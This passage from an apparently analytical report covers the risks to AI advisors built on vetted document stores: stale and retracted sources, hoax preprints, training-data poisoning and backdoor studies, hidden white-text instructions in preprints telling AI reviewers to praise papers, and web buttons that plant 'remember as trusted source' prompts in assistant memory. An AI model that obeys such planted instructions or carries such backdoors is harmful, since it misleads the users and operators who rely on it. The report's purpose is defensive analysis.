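| Figures written to evade the new check | 139 | not reported | 31% |

These results weaken the case for the first version of RAGShield, which relied on a similarity check to catch small changes to figures. The check never ran on documents already in the store, but even if it had, it would probably have stopped few of the insider's edits, because changing 1788 to 1789 barely changes a document's vector.

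The perfect score on the tax publications covers only items that appeared in at least two passages. Patil made the 430 alterations from 86 such items, out of 199 in the register. The test left out the other 113, which had no second passage for the method to compare. Patil also altered only values that the software had extracted. All five publications come from the same agency, so if the agency had copied a mistake from one to another, the check would have treated the mistake as correct.

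All the evasions in the third test worked by expressing the number in a form that the pattern matching did not recognize, such as "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars", "$15.5K" or "103.3% of the prior year amount". The software caught every false value it extracted. Patil argues that unusual formats also make the language model less likely to use the figure. That may hold for the very small model in the paper's tests, but a current model can easily interpret "$15.5K".

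The rate of false alarms is harder to judge. Patil found none in 100 Wikipedia passages, but those passages contained no government figures that the software might have flagged. A genuine new tax allowance conflicts with every older document in the store, just as a forged one does. A known schedule of changes helps to tell the two apart, but many subjects have no such schedule.

The approach suits tax tables, drug doses and other facts that several documents state as exact numbers. It can't check a sentence such as "this bridge is safe for heavy vehicles" because the sentence contains no value to extract.

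### Retracted papers and official errors

Publishers have already corrected some false statements in approved sources, but the corrections are in separate documents. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched public datasets for errors that the responsible institution had later corrected. For example, the French text of a 2002 EU directive said that employers must keep certain records for at least one year, when the correct period is two years.

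In a large collection of EU law, 1,989 of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test for (95.5%) were still uncorrected. In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without changes of scope, which are the most debatable, the number is 20. These errors were present at publication, unlike those in guidance that was once correct but has since been superseded.

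Collections of scientific papers have a similar problem with retractions. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a collection used for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. A retracted paper isn't always false. Retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27% of the papers and fabricated or falsified data for 7%, while others cite plagiarism or duplicate publication.

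An AI model did almost all the reading and classifying for this study, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. Several of the study's quality checks failed at first. The general finding is still easy to believe, because a collection of original publications won't contain corrections unless somebody adds them.

Models are poor at spotting retracted papers from memory. Thelwall asked the same three open models about 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide public attention. The models described only 12% to 18% of the articles as retracted, and the reasons they gave for those were often made up.

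Looking the paper up works much better. Of 397 retracted papers that Gracia drew at random and found in OpenAlex, a free index of research, the index had marked 392 as retracted. An operator can run this check before each import with little effort, using only the paper's identifier.

Labels also help with corrected laws. Gracia showed five models the faulty and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version carried its date and a note that one was a correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The labels made the test easy, but an operator can attach the same labels to stored documents.

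Otherwise sound documents can continue to cite retracted research. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added just over half before the retraction, and another 20% afterwards without a warning in the text. These faulty citations remained for a median of 3.7 years. Editors were slower to correct citations of papers that scientists had cited often, perhaps because such papers look authoritative. A human reviewer of a document store may well make the same mistake.

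### Planted text in preprints and Wikipedia

People have also put false or manipulative text into respected places on purpose. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania. They published two blog posts about it and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing the disease as real or suggesting it to users.

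The team had made the hoax easy to spot. They thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the papers, and in at least one they wrote, "This entire paper is made up". Anyone who read the two papers would have rejected them, but an operator who had approved the preprint server as a source would have admitted both.

A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, later cited one of the hoax preprints as genuine research, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. The paper itself contained no jokes, so a reviewer would have had to look up the reference to catch the error. Bixonimania is a single case, and the chatbots were public products without a restricted store, so it is no basis for estimating how often such hoaxes succeed.

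Hidden instructions have appeared in preprints too. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding them in 17 papers by authors from 14 institutions. The authors had used white or tiny letters to tell AI reviewers to give only positive comments. A person reading the page would not see the text, but software that extracts text from the file would pass it to the model. Converting the file to an image and reading the text back would remove most white text, and comparing the result with the text extracted from the file would show what was hidden.

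Wikipedia's editors remove most hoaxes quickly, but some survive for years. In 2016, Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec tested whether people could tell hoaxes from real articles. Shown one of each, people correctly identified the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These were ordinary readers, and a specialist would presumably do better on a familiar subject.

Creston Brooks and colleagues reported in 2024 that detectors flagged more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles from that August as machine-written, at a setting that flagged 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. A machine-written article can be correct, but an operator who uses Wikipedia as independent confirmation of a model's answer can no longer assume that a person wrote the article.

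### How much cleaner approved sources are

All these sources are very likely still far cleaner than the open web, as supporters of restricted stores can point out. English Wikipedia cites 1,590,982 scientific papers, according to Shi and colleagues. Even if the 1,181 citations of retracted work each referred to a different paper, retracted papers would make up only 0.07% of that total.

The size of the difference is harder to establish. Web pages have no equivalent of a retraction, so nobody can calculate the same rate for them. The closest figures for the web measure opportunities for attack, such as Carlini and colleagues' figure for the share of images on expired domains. A fair comparison would have the same experts check random documents from an approved list and from the web, but none of these studies did that.

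The low rate is reassuring for honest errors. If a store of a million papers contained retracted work at Wikipedia's rate, it would hold about 740 retracted papers, and a lookup as reliable as the one in Gracia's sample would miss about nine of them. The lookup would also miss every flawed paper not yet retracted, and journals can be slow to retract. *Scientific Reports* took more than four years to retract a paper that had copied a student's thesis, although the student reported it within about a month of publication.

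The low average is less reassuring when someone is trying to get a document in, because they need only one approved source with a weak entry check and can try the easiest one first. The easiest source for Osmanovic Thunström's team was a preprint server.

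## Information that reaches the advisor outside the document store

Signatures and vetting apply only to what enters the document store. If an advisor is built on a language model, the model's weights also hold what it learned in training, much of it from the open web, and no retrieval rule removes that. The fifth premise of the case for a restricted store, that false claims and instructions have no other way in, is therefore false for such an advisor. It would have been true of the oracle proposed in 2012, which kept all its background information in a read-only module that operators could disconnect.

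Text also reaches the advisor through users' questions, its memory of earlier sessions, model updates and the software that prepares documents for search. Operators can apply some of the store's protections to these routes.

| Route | Freezing | Signing | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fixes the weights, including any errors in them | Shows who released the model | Possible only before training, usually by the developer |
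| Questions and attached files | Impossible, since each one is new | Possible for files | Quick automated checks |
| Memory of earlier sessions | Possible if operators clear or lock the memory | Shows which session wrote a note | Possible, but notes accumulate with use |
| Model updates | Operators can delay or refuse them | Possible | Operators can review their own training text and test the new model |
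| File-reading and search software | Possible | Possible | Operators can test it, but seldom see what its neural networks learned from |

### Knowledge held in the weights

Suppose a truck manual in the document store tells mechanics to use a certain brake fluid "or equivalent", and an engineer asks which other fluids are safe. The advisor retrieves the right page, but it lists no equivalents. The model may supply them from its training data, perhaps from a mistaken post on a motoring forum. The answer would then cite the approved and signed manual, even though the dangerous advice came from the training data.

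The weights probably matter less when the store gives a clear answer. In the 2024 poisoning tests, GPT-4 followed the planted passages on more than 90% of questions, and it could presumably have answered some of them from memory. A model that relies this heavily on retrieved text should usually follow a correct passage over a false memory too.

Operators may not know how old the model's knowledge from training is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that based health advice on outdated, less protective thresholds without indicating any uncertainty. It also notes that a developer's stated cutoff date, after which no information should be included in the training data, can be hard to interpret. An operator can hash the weights file and check the developer's signature on it, but nobody can read the file to find out which claims it contains.

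### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes what was then the largest experiment on planting behaviour through training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, so the largest received more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

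The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase is in the input. The intended behaviour was to write gibberish after the phrase. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the phrase.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

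Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

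A backdoor is also harder to use against an isolated advisor, because an outsider cannot type in the trigger phrase. The phrase would have to arrive in a stored document or a user's question. A false claim learned in training needs no trigger phrase, but the study did not measure how many documents it takes to teach a model such a claim.

### From a web page to the finished model

The study placed its documents directly in the training set, whereas an outsider has to get them there through the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in public comment sections would make it through. They worked on saved pages and posted nothing on live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters:

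0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed strings of nonsense but left about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims.

Text that reaches the training data may still have little effect. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, then gave them clean instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor survived later clean training, and survived more strongly in larger models, up to four billion parameters. The two results may be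 compatible, since ordinary training examples can correct a general bias but never contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor.

### Training and retrieval as separate channels

An operator might argue that none of this matters if the retrieval rules are strict enough. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, explain why that argument fails. They study models that draw on a personal archive of diaries, messages and machine-written summaries, but their reasoning applies to any store with an approval rule. They begin with the conditions under which excluded text can have no influence on an answer:

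O = F(P, q, V; ω)

O is the answer, P is the approval rule, q is the question and V is the approved material the system selects for it. ω stands for random choices that don't depend on excluded text. F is everything the system does with these inputs, and it must not depend on the archive in any other way.

Suppose two document stores are identical except that one also holds a forged brake manual, which the rule excludes. V is the same for both, so every input to F is the same, and the system gives each possible answer with the same probability for both stores.

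For a model that keeps learning, the same must hold for every change to its weights, written θ:

θ(next) = Train(θ(now), V; ω)

The proof requires each update to depend only on approved material. If the model was trained on the forged manual, its weights may differ from what they would otherwise have been, so F itself depends on excluded text and the proof no longer applies. Alpay and Alpay state that filtering the manual out of retrieval afterwards does not fix this.

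The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a model that doesn't meet it may still answer well. Almost any model trained on the open web fails to meet it for its training text. Operators can still get a narrower guarantee for documents written after training. If they freeze the weights, those documents cannot have shaped them, and a strict retrieval rule can then exclude the documents' influence. The theorem doesn't protect against false claims in the question or in approved documents, because it takes the question as given and treats approved documents as acceptable whether or not they are true.

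### Filtering the training data

The direct remedy is to vet what the model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for one subject by removing material related to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter discarded all of these, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of them and restored the harmless ones.

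Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The removed knowledge was hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens (word pieces) of text about the subject. This suggests that the models had not learned the subject, rather than having learned only to avoid it.

The filtered models could still use information on the missing subject when someone supplied it. In a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, they did well if the input included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could therefore give only trusted users access to a database on a sensitive subject. That would come close to the 2012 design, since the subject would be absent from the model and present only in a part that operators can disconnect. But because a filtered model can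 use the passages it is given, it can also repeat a forged one, and it has less knowledge of its own that would contradict the forgery.

Filtering documents by subject is much easier than filtering them for accuracy, because no list of terms separates a false repair instruction from a correct one. Vetting a training corpus for accuracy would therefore have all the problems of vetting a document store, but with far more text to check.

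An imperfect filter may do more good in training than in a document store. If it caught 95% of 250 planted documents, about 12 would remain, far fewer than the 100 that proved too few in the study by Souly and colleagues. In a document store, those 12 could each mislead the advisor on a different question. An attacker targeting the training data could respond by planting 5,000 documents, of which 250 would get past the filter on average. The number needed may also be quite different for other behaviours.

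Planting false knowledge may be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately wrong versions of biology papers, hoping to suppress the correct knowledge further. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often increased the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the separately written documents didn't form a coherent false picture, though a determined attacker might produce one.

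### Models trained only on old text

Some developers restrict training data by date instead of by subject. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Developers mostly build them to test forecasts or study history without information about later events. An operator could use one to make sure that the weights contain no information newer than the document store.

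The most detailed figures on lost ability come from models whose training text ends much earlier. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. Their paper, *A Language Model from 1913*, compares both models with ordinary ones on tests that include ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing scores about 25% on either test.

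| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie scores only slightly above GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of its size. Qwen3-4B, also a small model by current standards, scores far above both.

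Much of this gap comes from the age of the training text rather than from the cutoff itself. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie with the same design and computing power. Removing questions about later knowledge roughly halved the difference between the two models.

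Scanning errors account for some of the rest. In a separate test, models trained on uncorrected scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

A vetted collection of modern text would avoid the scanning errors and old-fashioned language, but it could still be too small. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. None of these projects vetted modern text for accuracy, so their results don't directly show how much ability a model would lose by training only on vetted text.

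Date limits also let later information through. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a library catalogue that dated some journals by their first issue. Under lenient scoring, one version of TypewriterLM recalled 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, but only 20% of those before it. Because recall was low even for earlier events, this isn't a sensitive test for leaks.

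Even a perfect cutoff keeps out only later falsehoods. A model trained on text from before 1931 has learned the medical errors of 1930.

### Questions and attached files

A user can pass on a false claim without meaning to. If an analyst asks, "Now that the port is closed, where should the ship go?", the advisor may accept the closure and recommend another port, even though no document in the store mentions a closure. Freezing and signing the documents can't prevent this. The operators can instruct the advisor to check a question's assumptions against the store and state which ones it could not confirm.

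Attached files are a larger gap, because any employee can bring in a whole document that no reviewer has seen. The operators could accept only signed files, but users often attach a document because it is new. A reasonable compromise is to label the file as unvetted, keep it out of the shared store and mark any answer that relies on it. A poisoned attachment then affects only that user's session, as long as the advisor doesn't retain it for other sessions.

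### Memory of earlier sessions

Many assistants save notes about a user and read them in later sessions. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A user who clicks one sends the assistant a prepared prompt, which may tell it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count doesn't show how many of these attempts succeeded.

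A web button can't reach an isolated advisor, but a user could paste in text with a similar instruction. An honest mistake can persist in the same way. If the advisor reads an article that falsely reports a port closure and saves the note "port closed", the note remains even after the operators delete the article and issue a clean snapshot of the store.

Labelling such notes may not be enough. Alpay and Alpay gave a very small model 32 invented cases and asked about each one twice. With the original records labelled by source, it answered 45 of 64 questions correctly. When the researchers added one clearly labelled machine-written summary that contradicted the record, it answered 34 correctly. With five copies it answered 32, the same as guessing. When they removed the summaries before the model saw them, the score necessarily stayed at 45, because the prompt was the same as the original.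 A stronger model would probably make better use of the labels, but removal works regardless of the model's ability.

The simplest protection is to clear the advisor's memory after every session, as many classified systems do to keep secrets. Operators who want to keep notes can record which documents each note came from and delete it when they withdraw any of those documents. Copies of a note should keep the same record, so that five notes based on one article don't look like five independent sources.

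### Model updates

An operator can replace the model with a newer one or continue training it on local data. Either change can introduce claims that the store's reviewers never saw. Souly and colleagues found that in this later training, as in the original training, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. When they increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the same number of poisoned ones worked almost as well. Operators therefore can't rely on harmless data to dilute the poisoned examples, and have to find and remove them. This is more practical than in the original training because the datasets are much smaller and operators often assemble them themselves.

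Users' questions can also become training data, and one user's false claim could then reach other users through the model's weights. A static model, such as Microsoft's isolated GPT-4, avoids this.

Before installing an update, operators can ask the old and new models the same past questions, using the same frozen store and settings. If they repeat each question to allow for random variation, any consistent difference comes from the new model. This can reveal changes in the model's factual answers or usual behavior, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the poisoned models in the study by Souly and colleagues behaved normally when the trigger phrase was absent. Operators should also keep the old weights so they can revert if users later report errors.

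### Software that reads and searches the files

Before the advisor can search a scanned document, software has to turn the image into text. Levine and colleagues found that AI transcription tools sometimes inserted modern facts into pages from before 1931. A tool with the same fault could add a false sentence to a sound manual after a reviewer had approved the original. Reviewers should check the converted text, and the operators should sign both that text and the scan.

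The search software can also let excluded documents affect an answer without showing them to the model. Alpay and Alpay point out that their guarantee fails if excluded text changes which approved passages the system selects. For example, Suzuki's deleted document still influenced keyword rankings. Building a separate index from only the approved documents prevents this.

The encoder is harder to clean because it is a neural network with its own training data. Alpay and Alpay note that an encoder that has learned from excluded text breaks the guarantee, just as a main model that had learned from it would. Operators can freeze and sign the encoder, and compare its rankings with those of an unrelated encoder on a set of important questions. A large difference can show which questions need a human to check the retrieved passages. It doesn't prove that either encoder is poisoned, since any two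 ordinary encoders disagree on about half of their top 50 results.

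## How a frozen store goes out of date and what that does to answers

Many of the protections described so far work by slowing change. Operators hold imports for a few days, review documents before admitting them and keep the store fixed between releases. During that time, agencies amend their rules and manufacturers revise their manuals. The case for a restricted store assumes, as its sixth premise, that the resulting loss of freshness and coverage is bearable. Whether the loss of freshness is bearable depends on how fast the subject changes and whether the store records when each document stopped applying.

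A stale document is one that was correct when a reviewer approved it but no longer applies. It still passes every check on origin and integrity, because its signature is valid and its hash matches.

Outdated entries in official databases can have terrible consequences. In February 2026, missiles struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 165 children, teachers and parents. According to the law and policy site Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and that the cause was outdated intelligence data. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target because it had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed analysts who missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. An AI advisor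 reading that database would have found a genuine entry from a trusted agency that was out of date.

### The average stale share

A simple model gives the share of a store that is stale. Let λ be the rate at which newer information replaces documents, T the number of months between releases, and D the number of months that review takes. The chance that a document is still current t months after the operators copied it is e^(−λt). Users read it when it is between D months old, on the day of release, and D + T months old, just before the next one. Averaging over that period gives:

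stale share = 1 − e^(−λD) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula, without the review delay, for local copies of web pages.

Medical guidance offers some real values for λ, which equals the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the median life in months. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it, and the median drug recommendation 335 days. An earlier study of ordinary NICE guidelines found a median of 60 months.

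| Documents | λ per month | Release every 6 months, no review delay | Every 6 months, one-month review | Monthly, no review delay | Monthly, one-month review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NICE guidelines | 0.0116 | 3.4% | 4.5% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Invented example | 0.0200 | 5.8% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| COVID-19 recommendations | 0.0286 | 8.1% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| COVID-19 drug recommendations | 0.0630 | 16.7% | 21.8% | 3.1% | 9.0% |

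When these shares are small, they are close to λ × (D + T/2), so a month of review raises them about as much as two extra months between releases.

In the model, documents go out of date at random, independently and at one constant rate, and each release replaces every stale document. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of randomness in 1999 by downloading about 720,000 web pages a day for four months. The gaps between changes fitted it well, though a page can change without its main claim becoming false.

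The NICE data fit a constant rate less well. At a constant rate, a quarter of the recommendations should have lasted more than 1,478 days, twice the median, but a quarter actually lasted more than 781 days, so many must have ended at around the same time. Dividing all the updates and withdrawals by the total days observed gives a higher rate, 0.047 a month, which raises the stale share in the first column from 8.1% to 12.9%. That rate may be too high, because it includes minor edits such as changed links. An operator can use the table to distinguish an expected stale share of 1% from one of 10%, but not 8% from 9%.

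Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that refreshing documents in proportion to how often they change keeps fewer of them current than refreshing them all equally often. A document that changes nine times a day is soon out of date again, so most of the effort spent refreshing it is wasted. In one of their examples, the best schedule never refreshed the fastest-changing page. Their measure counts every page equally, whereas an operator may care far more about one drug dose than a hundred office procedures. Even so, a store with monthly releases probably shouldn't contain a port timetable that changes daily.

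### Faster releases and less time for review

Releasing more often cannot remove the delay caused by review. As T approaches zero, the stale share approaches 1 − e^(−λD), which is 2% for λ = 0.02 and a one-month review. To get below that, the operators have to review faster. If the same reviewers must finish one batch before starting the next, they also have to finish each batch within a month to keep up with monthly releases.

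Software developers face a similar conflict when they install updates. An attacker who takes over a popular package can publish a malicious version, which automated tools then install in thousands of projects. In November 2025, William Woodruff proposed a "cooldown", a fixed wait before installing any new version. Willison (2025) explains in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that people usually spot such attacks quickly, often within hours. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package managers need to cool down* that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them.

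For a document store with λ = 0.02, a seven-day wait adds only about half a percentage point to the stale share and may stop many attacks on popular sources. It would do less to protect an obscure manual, because few people outside the organisation read it and a false sentence could go unnoticed for years. For such documents, the operators need to allow time for a reviewer to check the content, which is a greater burden than the seven-day wait.

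### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

A stale share of 8% would matter little if models ignored outdated documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether they do. Every outdated claim came from a dated official source, and none was planted, despite the paper's title.

The researchers collected 317 cases in which the correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overturned its 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the current answer, the old answer and a short text supporting each answer.

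They first asked each model the question alone. If it answered correctly, they asked again with the outdated text in the prompt:

flip rate = questions answered correctly alone but not with the outdated text / questions answered correctly alone

This measure excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 200.

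In medicine, one outdated text, introduced only by a neutral heading with the year, flipped 30% of the small Llama model's correct answers and 37% of the small Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicted with what the models already knew raised those rates to 66% and 75%.

Operators of a restricted store have good reason to give that instruction, because the model's own knowledge comes from unvetted training data and they want its answers to come from approved documents. But it also makes the model more likely to accept an approved document that no longer applies. The table shows flip rates for the four open models under this instruction.

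| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models did no better overall and did worse in medicine. An April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly without documents. Adding one outdated text then overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the last two samples are very small.

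Turning off retrieval isn't a good remedy, because the models' own knowledge is also out of date. On recent medical changes, accuracy without documents ranged from 61% for the smallest Qwen model to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Given the current text, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. The models followed whatever text they were given, so a store is very useful while it is current but harmful once it is stale.

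The test was harsher than ordinary retrieval in one respect, because each outdated document was a single sentence recommending the old approach, with no other passage to contradict it. A real guideline would contain more clues to its age, but a small vetted store may well have only one document on a subject.

### Publication dates and end dates

One simple solution might be to put a date on every document. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 cases in which an official source stated when the old advice stopped applying. They gave four models the same old text twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old answer was correct on the earlier date but wrong on the later one, so a model that used the dates properly would change its answer.

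In a second version, the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table. The figures below are the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later one, so 100 points means the model always switched.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
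| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The difference makes sense because a manual's age alone doesn't show whether it is out of date. A manual from 2019 may still be correct in 2026. But if the prompt says that the manual stopped applying in March 2025, the model only has to compare two dates. Experiments on the large models' internal activity support this explanation. Moving the representation of the question's date from one prompt into the other largely reversed the model's preference, and some of the components involved also handled ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

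Asking a model to judge whether a document is outdated is less reliable than having software remove expired documents before the model sees them, because the model can misjudge a document or fail to act on its own judgment. When asked, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical texts as superseded, but it also mislabelled 39 of the 87 current ones. In a separate prompt, it still failed on 35 of 53 questions after reading the outdated texts.

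### Old and new versions in the same store

A store can also contain the current document alongside the one it replaced. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measure how often search then returns the wrong version. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots, extracted facts that had changed and built a store containing both old and new versions of each article.

With ordinary keyword search, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. Vector search had the same difficulty. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days", where both versions are almost equally similar to a question about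 it.

Ouyang and colleagues then measured the effect of one outdated passage when the prompt also contained the current one. Each prompt in these tests also included two passages on a similar subject that didn't answer the question. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
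|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

The prompts included the current date, each passage's last modification date, and an instruction to prefer the newest information. Putting the newest passages first raised the large Llama model's score to 88% but lowered the Qwen model's to 41%, so an operator would have to test the order again after changing models.

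A frozen store that keeps only one version of each article avoids this conflict, but that version may be outdated. Ouyang and colleagues found that models gave more wrong answers when retrieval returned only outdated passages than when it returned nothing relevant, because with nothing relevant they more often said they didn't know. Removing a stale document can therefore reduce wrong answers even before a replacement is ready.

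Newer models may be less easily misled by wrong documents, but the evidence on outdated ones is indirect. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested models on exam questions, using documents with invented errors to represent stale content and other faults. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% without documents, nearly 100% with correct ones and about 75% when all the retrieved documents supported a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B fell from 100% with correct documents to 30% with wrong ones. Unlike these invented errors, a stale claim was once true, and it may be harder to reject because the model's training data probably contains many older texts that repeat it.

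### Re-ranking and explicit replacement

Operators can try to deal with old versions during the search. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker on a store with one current and two outdated documents per question. It scored the best four matches as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text says that it replaces earlier advice

The recency score ran from 0 for the oldest year in the store to 1 for the newest. With accurate dates, the share of answers spoiled by outdated text fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points across two models and two subjects, but 53% to 61% of answers were still spoiled. Without dates, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

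*FRESCO* (2026), a set of test questions for re-rankers, includes recent passages that lack the answer and older ones that give a wrong one, so a rule that simply prefers new text would fail on it. For example, a recent news story may mention a tax allowance only in passing, while the official page that sets it out is two years old and still in force.

Recording directly that one document or fact has replaced another works better. VersionRAG, a system that tracks versions, answered 90% of questions correctly in its developers' test, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a store that retires an old value when a newer statement gives a different value for the same fact. When the system had to answer, ordinary retrieval returned the old value 15% to 40% of the time, and this method reduced the rate to about zero. Yadav works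 for the company that makes the product. In a store that accepts unvetted text, this rule would let a forged new value automatically retire the true one.

### Validity dates and withdrawal notices

These results suggest that operators should store four extra items with each document, under the same signature as its other provenance data:

- the date from which it applies
- the date on which it stops applying, if anyone knows it
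- the date by which somebody must check that it still applies
- the identifier of the document that replaces it, once there is one

The retrieval software can then exclude documents that don't apply on the date the question is about. That date is usually today, but a lawyer may ask what a rule required in 2023 and need the old version.

Often nobody knows the end date in advance. A temporary tax rule may state its last day, but a brake manual applies until the manufacturer issues another. The date for the next check then has to come from an estimate. If the operators accept a chance p that a document has gone stale before anyone checks it, they should check it after:

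t = −ln(1 − p) / λ

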